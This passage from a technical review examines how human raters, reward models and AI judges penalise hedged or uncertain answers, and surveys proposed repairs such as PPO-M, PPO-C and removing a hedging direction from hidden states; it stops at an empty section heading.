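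The study's list of strengtheners is also very broad. It includes "must", "will", "should" and "fact", so "the oven must be hot" in a recipe counts as confident language. It also includes "likely" and "I believe", which many readers would call hedges. With a stricter list, the three majorities could shrink or disappear. And if chatbots wrote some of the examples, the strengtheners in them could have come from earlier preference training.

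Ulmer and colleagues also compared how often six commercial models used markers with how often those markers appear in news, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books. The rankings agreed moderately, with Kendall's τ between 0.33 and 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts. Any fluent writer of English would also use common markers more than rare ones, so the correlation does little to explain why a model prefers strengtheners to hedges.

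In a more informative test, the six models answered the same 250 trivia questions while playing different roles. In a neutral role, most of them expressed confidence in words or numbers but not both, or didn't express it at all. When they played a citizen speaking to a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. This resembles the way people hedge when speaking to someone of higher status. A fixed penalty on hedges wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, although it could reduce hedging in every role.

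Language also makes a difference. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese were hedges. Strengtheners made up 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly match those linguists have found among human speakers, so OpenAI's rewards didn't make GPT-4o express confidence the same way in every language. The English-only results of Zhou and colleagues may not apply to a language in which hedging is the norm.

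The best way to separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training is to measure one model at every stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this for an open model called Zephyr. Its developers started with Mistral-7B, fine-tuned it on UltraChat conversations, and then trained it on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The probabilities for the first word of the model's answer became more concentrated after fine-tuning, and again after preference training. This favours the explanation that both stages reduce hedging, but the evidence is indirect, because a model with highly concentrated probabilities could still begin nearly every answer with "I think". Running Zhou and colleagues' phrase counts on the same three checkpoints would show at which stage the hedges disappear.

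## How human raters judge assertive, doubtful and vague answers

The preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched can't show whether raters rejected hedged answers because they were hedged or because they were wrong. Separating the two requires comparing how people react to confident and doubtful wording of the same content. The main studies of chatbot raters only approximate that test, because their confident and doubtful answers also differ in substance. Their results suggest that people trust a confident tone too much and dislike expressions of doubt that replace an answer. There is much less evidence that people dislike a definite answer that also expresses some uncertainty.

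### Errors that a confident tone hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, another scored their quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of checkers found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

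| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in them. Answers that misrepresented the user's request followed the same pattern. The crowdworkers noticed this problem in 2.6% of the authoritative answers, and the researchers noticed it in 19.3%.

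The researchers' error rates come from 300 answers. If they split these evenly across the five versions of the instructions, each rate is based on about 60 answers, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight errors. They also knew what they were testing, and they describe their checks as not strictly unbiased.

Crowdworkers had little time to look things up. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers rated these answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. A bad first impression seems to affect other judgements, so a hedge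 that makes an answer look weak could also make it look wrong.

Crowdworkers gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores, but those scores don't isolate the effect of the hedges, because the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater may have marked that answer down because it lacked the recipe, rather than because it was hedged.

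Across the whole set, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since good answers may seem more assertive. Raters were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, which makes the correlation harder to interpret because a complete, useful answer is persuasive however it is phrased. An assertive answer can still contain disclaimers. Llama 2's authoritative version of the gin recipe included advice to see a medical professional before drinking any alcohol.

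### Users who don't want to hear "I can't"

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied people who judged answers to their own questions, whereas crowdworkers judge answers to questions they didn't ask. The data came from 5,240 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored every answer on 29 properties, and the researchers then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and equally well on all the others.

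Users clearly disliked answers that admitted limits. The researchers divided the questions into 16 overlapping groups, and admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties in 14 of them. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation. The two exceptions were exam questions and practical writing such as emails. In both, an authoritative tone was among the three best-liked properties.

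However, an answer counted as "admitting limits" if the chatbot said it couldn't do something, such as search the internet, or conceded a mistake. A hedged claim like "I think antibiotics probably won't cure a cold" wouldn't count. The property is closer to abstention than to hedging, and with an unsafe request it often amounts to a refusal. The regression adjusts for how informative and relevant each answer is, but only on a coarse scale from 0 to 3, so some of the dislike could still be disappointment at getting no answer.

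Li and colleagues also found that users were fairly tolerant of errors. All else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival won 63% of the time, and having fewer minor errors made no difference. This weakens the idea that raters in the data of Zhou and colleagues rejected hedged answers only because they were wrong. If right answers beat wrong ones just 63% of the time, errors could explain the gap in hedging only if about three in four pairs contained one right answer and one wrong one. If raters always chose the right answer, one in five would be enough. The 63% comes from different people and questions, so this comparison is rough, but it makes it more likely that raters disliked hedging itself to some extent.

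### Seven datasets with different signs

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for patterns in preference data without choosing the features in advance. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring parts, to reduce these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. A language model described each feature in words, and another checked the description against 300 further pairs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length.

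They applied this to seven datasets. These are the features closest to hedging, caution and disclaimers:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
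| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU (safety data) | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU | Uses hedging and tentative language | +3 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
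| Tulu (labels mostly from a language model) | Mentions being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20 |

Definitive answers gained votes on Reddit but lost them in PRISM. The topics probably explain much of this difference, because the PRISM conversations often concerned contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The PRISM raters also disliked responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, and they took 14 points off chatbots that wouldn't give an opinion on controversial topics. They seem to have wanted substantive answers that didn't take sides.

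The three-point positive effect of hedging in the PKU data may be noise, since only seven of the 16 PKU features predicted people's choices reliably and ten had larger effects than hedging. In Community Alignment, raters hardly minded answers that said the best choice depends on the person's circumstances, and the effect was near zero. Such answers are cautious, but they also give people information they can use.

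The features with the largest penalties each combine several behaviours. The Arena feature covers disclaimers, hypothetical framing and attributing claims to other people. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When the researchers reran that analysis with a different text representation, the closest match to a similar feature described answers that deflect the question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Raters may therefore have been penalising the missing answer more than the doubt. None of the seven lists has a feature for advice to see a professional, so these results can't show how people rate it.

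The effects are also correlations. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, which makes it less likely that hedged answers lost for being wrong. But it also means the results provide little evidence about factual questions. In HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved, so most of what drives those choices remains unexplained.

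Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not it caused people's choices. They demonstrated this with refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 points. A reward model trained on the Arena data picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on other tests stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues had proposed swapping labels to correct the penalty on hedges. The refusal experiment suggests that this could work, provided the swapped pairs are ones where the raters chose badly.

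### Vague answers without hedges

An answer can also avoid commitment by being vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how people and reward models respond to vague answers on 100 questions about research on language technology. For each question, they had a language model rewrite GPT-4o's answer as a series of broad claims. Following the method of Reber and colleagues, they then had the vague version rewritten to be specific again and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

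On average, the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. They picked the vague version much more often than people did. Across all five features tested, which also included length and jargon, models and people disagreed in 39.4% of comparisons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalise them less when choosing training data. But the relationship between vagueness and human choices was about the same in a sample of the training data as in the test pairs. The reward models therefore seem to have learned a preference for vagueness that their raters didn't have, or at least to have greatly exaggerated a slight one. Further training on pairs in which the vague answer loses reduced the models' disagreement with humans on vagueness by 22.8 percentage points.

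A policy trained against such a reward model could learn to avoid commitment by being vague, which a count of hedges would not detect. An edit meant to change something else can also add hedges. In the study's sample of a lengthened answer, the statement that exercise "improves cardiovascular health" became a statement that people who exercise "may experience" better cardiovascular function.

### "I'm not sure" and "70% likely"

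In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, the psychologists Gaertig and Simmons (2018) report evidence against a general preference for certainty. Across eleven studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then predicted the outcome of an uncertain event. They thought better of confident advisers than of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

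An adviser can be confident about an uncertain matter. "There's a 70% chance of rain" gives a definite estimate, whereas "I'm not sure, but it might rain" suggests the speaker may not know much about the weather. The capital-cities experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this distinction, since people relied on "I'm fairly certain it's" far more often than on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". However, those two phrases also express different amounts of doubt, so comparing them doesn't isolate the distinction.

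The result may not carry over to factual questions, because people may accept probabilities in forecasts but penalize them in factual answers. Nobody can be certain who will win a match next week, so an adviser who claims to be certain looks foolish. But the capital of Mauritania is a matter of record, and a chatbot that says it is 70% sure of the answer may look as though it should have known.

### What a rater's click measures

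*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rater's click on the plain answer may not reflect a genuine preference for it, though developers usually treat it as one. Some raters have no view and click because the task requires an answer. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and might choose differently if the same content were worded differently. A click can also reflect a flaw in the task, such as an unclear question. The paper draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions often changed between interviews.

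Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These ratings were about harm, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But adding "I think" to an otherwise identical answer changes it only slightly, so raters may well form their preference as they click.

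Showing raters the same pair again weeks later, or in the opposite order, would reveal some of these unstable choices, but not a disagreement about what the question means. One rater may take "helpful" to mean easy to act on and consistently choose the plain answer, while another takes it to mean informative and consistently chooses the hedged one.

Discarding ties can make a weak preference look strong. Li and colleagues left ties out of their sample, and Movva and colleagues left them out when estimating preferences. Suppose 100 people compare a plain answer with its hedged version, and 80 see no difference, 12 pick the plain answer and 8 pick the hedged one. Without the ties, the plain answer wins 60% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.41 points between the two answers under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the ties are split evenly, it wins 52%, and the gap is 0.08. A reward model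 trained only on the decided pairs would learn a penalty for hedging five times as large as one trained with the ties split evenly.

The rater's knowledge also matters. In answers written with no instruction about tone, Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. An expert who notices that a confident claim is false has a reason, which a hurried crowdworker lacks, to prefer the hedged version. But the researchers only checked for errors and didn't score overall quality, so the study can't show whether experts would reward the hedge.

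Players in a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues learned from feedback to make good use of accurate hedges, although nobody asked them to rate the answers. Preference data normally records a single judgement, made before any such feedback. Raters could compare a plain answer with its hedged version before and after learning whether the claim was true. If they marked down hedges on false claims only before they knew the truth, the penalty would come from missing information, and developers could reduce it by giving raters the correct answers.

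## Newer reward models tested with confidence scores and hedged answers

Reward models score answers almost instantly, so researchers can compare thousands of answers with and without a given edit. Two studies did this, mostly with reward models newer than the one Zhou and colleagues tested. One added a numerical confidence score to each answer, and the other put a hedge in front of it. In both, expressing doubt usually lowered the reward, even when the answer was bad.

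### A confidence score at the end of an answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started from RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. They added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of the answers, and an instruction to the prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. Low ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high ratings were from 7 to 10. They compared answers in four set-ups:

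| Set-up | Answers compared | What the reward models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | Chosen and rejected | Mostly the chosen answer |
| Reversed ratings | Chosen with a low rating, rejected with a high one | The rejected answer much more often than without ratings |
| Same good answer | Chosen with a high rating, chosen with a low one | The high rating |
| Same bad answer | Rejected with a high rating, rejected with a low one | The high rating |

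A reward model's preference for high confidence scores is a fault only when the answer is bad, since the fair ordering described earlier allows it for good answers. The fault can matter in practice, because in the reversed set-up a high confidence score was often enough to make the worse answer win.

The main tests used ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot whose own probabilities can serve as a reward. Leng and colleagues repeated them on other reward models and found the same bias in all of them, at varying strengths. When they removed the instruction that asked for a rating, the bias weakened but didn't disappear, so some of the effect depends on the instruction explaining what the number means.

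The test has two weaknesses. First, a rating of 0 to 3 expresses extreme doubt, closer to a retraction than to "I think", and the test has no ratings from 4 to 6. Second, a rejected answer isn't always wrong. In one example, the rejected answer to a question about detailing a car recommends washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing, which seems sensible. The other answer was presumably better, but that doesn't justify a confidence rating of 2 for this one.

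Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of public chatbots before and after preference training. The chatbots' stated confidence on common-sense questions covered a fairly wide range before the training and was concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards. A biased reward would produce this shift, but the comparison can't rule out other causes because the developers had trained these chatbots earlier and for other purposes. The researchers' own training runs are better evidence.

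### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes for proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. PPO-M changes the reward model, while PPO-C keeps it and changes how its scores become rewards.

PPO-M takes an existing reward model and trains it further on four versions of each preference pair: the chosen answer with a high and a low rating, and the rejected answer with a high and a low rating. The loss, averaged over the pairs, is:

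loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Each half has the same form as the ordinary reward model loss. Suppose a biased reward model scores the high rating two points above the low one on every answer. The first half of the loss is then 0.13 and the second is 2.13, for a total of 2.25. A reward model that scored both ratings equally would have a total of 1.39. One that favoured the high rating by two points on chosen answers and the low rating by two points on rejected ones would have a total of 0.25. A fixed bonus for confidence therefore can't minimize the loss, because the total falls below 1.39 only if the reward model scores confidence differently on chosen and rejected answers.

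The pairs came from twelve public datasets, roughly 2,500 from each. Where a dataset graded its answers, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between the two grades. They did this partly because the answers in some maths pairs reach the same solution in two different ways, and training on those pairs would teach the reward model to prefer doubt about a right answer.

PPO-C deletes the confidence statement from an answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts that score:

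r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the size of the adjustment, which was 2 in the main experiments. Δ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch of answers, the new Δ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average score. If Δ is 1, the rewards for a better and a worse answer are:

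| Score without the confidence statement | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With w = 2, the formula can be rearranged as r − Δ = 2s(r̂ − Δ), so stated confidence works like the stake in a bet. Full confidence doubles the distance between the answer's score and the average, whether the score is above or below it. Zero confidence gives the average reward, however good or bad the answer is.

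The bet's reward is linear in s, so stating 70% is never best: a policy gains most by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average, and no confidence when it is below. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model should keep the policy from reaching these extremes, but the reward itself doesn't train the policy to give 70% a consistent meaning.

Neither repair checks whether an answer is correct. PPO-M relies on which answer won the comparison, and PPO-C relies on whether the score is above average. This makes them easy to use with ordinary preference data, including open-ended questions with no answer key. But if the reward model overrates a fluent but false answer, both methods will encourage the policy to sound sure of it.

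Another problem with PPO-C is that it compares scores across different prompts, and preference data doesn't determine those comparisons. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a different constant can be added to all the scores for each prompt without changing how well they fit the data. If every answer to an easy cooking question happens to score above Δ, PPO-C will reward confidence even in the wrong answers. The method in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this by basing the reward on whether the answer is correct.

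### Lower confidence, but not much better aimed

Leng and colleagues trained policies from two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating. As a control, they also trained with the same prompts but kept the original, biased reward model. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

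| Test | Ordinary PPO, no confidence prompts | Biased reward, with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
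| Professional knowledge | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The control shows how the biased reward affects a policy that must state its confidence during training. The policy learned to say it was certain of nearly everything. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which comes to about 99% or 100% on all six tests, although its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. The confidence prompts are unlikely to be the only cause, since PPO-M used the same ones. Ordinary PPO, whose prompts never asked for a rating, had a lower calibration error than the control on five of the six tests.

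PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced the error on every test, and accuracy stayed about the same. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, it was 76% with ordinary PPO and 77% with either PPO-M or PPO-C. But much of the improvement came from a general drop in confidence. With ordinary PPO, Llama3-8B got 11% of the maths questions right and its average stated confidence was about 99%. With PPO-C, it got 10% right and its average confidence was about 91%, which is better but still poorly calibrated.

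A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over the six tests above, Llama3-8B's AUC was 0.545 with ordinary PPO, 0.556 with PPO-M and 0.542 with PPO-C. Mistral-7B's averages were 0.540, 0.516 and 0.546. Leng and colleagues describe both repairs as raising the AUC. For Llama3-8B, both clearly did so compared with the control, which averaged 0.506. Compared with ordinary PPO, the repaired models gave lower ratings overall, but those ratings were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

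The PPO-M loss worked better in direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. In the direct-answer tests on Mistral-7B, adding the loss to this method raised the AUC on all six tests, from an average of 0.553 to 0.609. The calibration error on TruthfulQA fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Some of that drop came from the extra training data, since training on the same pairs without the confidence terms lowered the error to 0.212. On SciQ, however, the error was higher with the confidence terms (0.097) than with the extra data alone (0.015).

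Raising w from 0.5 to 2 in PPO-C cut Llama3-8B's calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but it also slightly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C gave worse calibration than either one alone on most tests, which is a little surprising because both methods are meant to improve calibration.

### A hedge in front of the answer

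Chatbots rarely give confidence ratings in their answers, but they say "I'm not sure" much more often. Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedges using their "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" template on four sets of questions with known answers, covering school maths, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

They tested five reward models. Three were from Skywork's second series, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which at the time led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was also near the top. The fifth was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023, which Zhou and colleagues had tested on unfinished sentences.

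The next table shows results averaged over the four question sets. Accuracy is how often a reward model scores the right answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
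| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five reward models preferred the direct version of a wrong answer, and hedging the right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The leaderboard's top model chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. On the maths questions, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

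The loss of accuracy gives a better idea of how large a penalty is than win rates alone. If a right answer scores higher than a wrong one but scores lower once it is hedged, the hedge must have reduced its reward by more than the original gap between the two. This happened on at least 27% of questions for Skywork-Llama-8B.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was the one exception to the general pattern. On PlausibleQA, the general-knowledge set, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. It also seemed to respond to difficulty. It preferred the direct version of the right answer 85% of the time when it ranked the right answer above the wrong one, but only 24% of the time when it got the ranking wrong. This better behaviour didn't carry over to the maths questions, where the model strongly favoured direct answers whether or not it ranked them correctly.

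Length can't explain much of the penalty, even though the hedge adds seven words and the four newer reward models tend to give long-winded answers lower scores. When Fein and colleagues expanded correct maths solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 in a separate test, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Adding the seven-word hedge lowered it by 27 points. DeBERTa, by contrast, strongly favours long answers, so length may have hidden part of its penalty for hedges.

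DeBERTa's small penalty should also be read with caution because the model had little accuracy to lose. Adding the 9.4 points back to 40% puts its accuracy on direct answers at about 50%, the same as guessing. Even so, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer about a third of the time. Such choices would probably have been rare if the penalty were as large as the 5.9 points that Zhou and colleagues measured on unfinished sentences. The results on complete answers therefore suggest that the older test exaggerated this model's penalty, as its design made likely.

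The newer models preferred direct answers much more consistently. Accuracy on the standard benchmark rose from 26% for DeBERTa to 89% for Skywork-Llama-8B, but the bias against hedging remained. If anything, it grew stronger, although five models that differ in many ways can't establish a trend.

### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and then reduces that list to a single score. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that changes when an answer is hedged, and removed it without retraining the model.

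First, they collected the hidden states for many hedged answers and for the direct versions of the same answers, taking them from the reward model's final layer at the last word. They averaged each group and subtracted the direct average from the hedged one. After scaling to length one, the difference gives a direction p that stands for hedging. This is the difference-of-means method. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then compute:

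new h = h − α(p · h)p

The term p · h measures how far the answer lies in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 projects the direction out, leaving the new hidden state with no component along it.

Suppose a hedge moves an answer three units along p, and the last step of the reward model subtracts two points for each unit. The hedge then lowers the score by six points. Setting α = 0.5 reduces this penalty to three points, and α = 1 removes it. With α = 1.5 the correction overshoots, and the hedge raises the score by three points. A real hedge also changes other parts of the hidden state, which the projection does not affect.

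At α = 1, the repair nearly eliminated the accuracy lost by hedging right answers. For the four newer models, the loss ranged from −1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 23 to 31 before. With Skywork-Llama-8B, a hedged right answer beat a direct wrong one 72% of the time, up from 46%. Hedged wrong answers beat direct wrong ones 60% to 70% of the time with the newer models, and 46% of the time with DeBERTa.

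Fein and colleagues also report that the repaired models adjust for their own uncertainty. When a reward model ranked the right answer first, it usually preferred the direct version of that answer, and when it ranked the answers wrongly, it usually preferred the hedged version. This would be impressive, since the method never uses information about which questions a model finds difficult.

But some of the pattern could come from chance. Scores contain random errors, and a reward model is more likely to rank a right answer first when the error happens to raise that answer's score. The hedged version of the answer has its own error, so it will tend to look worse by comparison. When the ranking is wrong, error has probably lowered the direct version's score, so the hedged version will tend to look better. DeBERTa shows the pattern too, although it was only guessing. After the repair, it preferred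 the direct version 59% of the time when its ranking was right and 40% when it was wrong, a gap of 19 points. The newer models had gaps of between 20 and 38 points, so only part of each gap, and hardly any of Skywork-Qwen-8B's, exceeds what the guessing model produced.

The repair did little harm to general performance. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' accuracy changed by between −0.2 and 0.6 points, while DeBERTa's fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Fein and colleagues also examined the 257 cases in which the repair changed a model's preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the others. The direction learned from one stock phrase therefore partly tracks expressions of doubt in normal writing. The effect was modest, and the test didn't measure whether the extra doubt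 was justified.

They tried a similar fix for verbalized confidence, using the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers because some reward models favored particular numbers. For each question, they checked whether the reward model scored the right answer highest and which confidence level it favored for that answer. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is ideal.

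| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, to the highest value in the table. It cut the correlation by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. In those models, the preference for a confidence level apparently contained useful information about correctness, and projecting out the preference removed that information too. At half strength, AllenAI-Llama-8B improved and Skywork-Llama-8B stayed about the same. A developer would have to use questions with known answers to find a suitable α for each reward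 model.

The uncertainty repair also depends heavily on one template. To check that a single direction was enough, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell hedged hidden states from direct ones. Its AUCs were between 0.81 and 1.00 at first, and fell almost to chance after they removed one direction. That is less surprising given that every hedged example starts with the same seven words. Hedges such as "possibly", "the evidence is mixed" and "I could be wrong about the dose" may affect the hidden state in different ways. All the questions also have a checkable answer, so the experiment can't show how the repair would affect advice about a career or a contested political issue.

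### From fixed answers to a trained policy

Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with the uncertainty repair, so its effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. The closest they came was best-of-N selection, which generates many answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, but they used it only for a separate repair aimed at length.

Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, explain why good results on fixed answers might not last. Features of answers tend to occur together, so if a policy's hedged answers are also longer or more agreeable, changing the reward for hedging will also change how often those features appear. The size of that change depends on the policy, which a test on a fixed set of answers doesn't involve. They prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem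 to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses four starting policies with the same reward models and test results that respond to the repair in four different ways.

They also trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a length penalty in some runs. As the penalty rose, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments that models process), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues had expected such a shift because hedges make answers longer. At their heaviest penalty, a ten-token hedge would lower an answer's score by 0.8 points through its length alone. The experiment measured stated confidence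 rather than verbal hedges, so it doesn't directly show that the model dropped hedges.

Repairing the score for hedges could have a similar side effect, perhaps longer answers or doubt attached to everything. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any repaired reward on at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and excessive agreement with the user as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information to rule out such side effects.

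The runs without a length penalty used the reward model that had lost 27 points of accuracy when right answers were hedged, yet the policy's stated confidence didn't change. A strong bias in paired edits therefore doesn't guarantee a more confident chatbot. One likely reason is that a policy can only learn from phrases it produces during training, and the general-purpose prompts in these runs may rarely have led it to state its confidence. The experiments by Leng and colleagues fit this explanation. Their policy, trained with a biased reward model, claimed near-total certainty on every test when the training prompts asked for confidence ratings, and was less extreme on most tests when they didn't.

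## AI judges that mark hedged answers down

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge follows written instructions, so a developer can try to change how it treats hedges by editing them. Instructions alone haven't made judges neutral. Five widely used models tested in 2024 tended to mark hedged answers down even when they were given the correct answer. Developers also give judges conflicting rules, with some discouraging hedges outright and others rewarding doubt about a wrong answer.

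### How a judge replaces a rater

Human ratings are expensive, especially in specialist fields. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with scores from a large language model acting as a judge. Thirty open models answer each prompt, the system picks two of the answers, and the judge scores both from 1 to 5. The higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair. Earlier pipelines of this kind helped train open models such as Zephyr and Tulu 3, so a judge that gives hedged answers lower scores can train a chatbot to hedge less, even if no human rater would have marked those answers down.

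In one version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge weighs the rubric's criteria and sets the overall score itself, and that score is used as the reward. A hedge could therefore lower the reward even if none of the criteria mentions hedging.

Judges also differ in the information they get. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) gives its judge reference material that the policy doesn't get. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gets only the prompt and the answer, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

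### Right answers that fail because of a hedge

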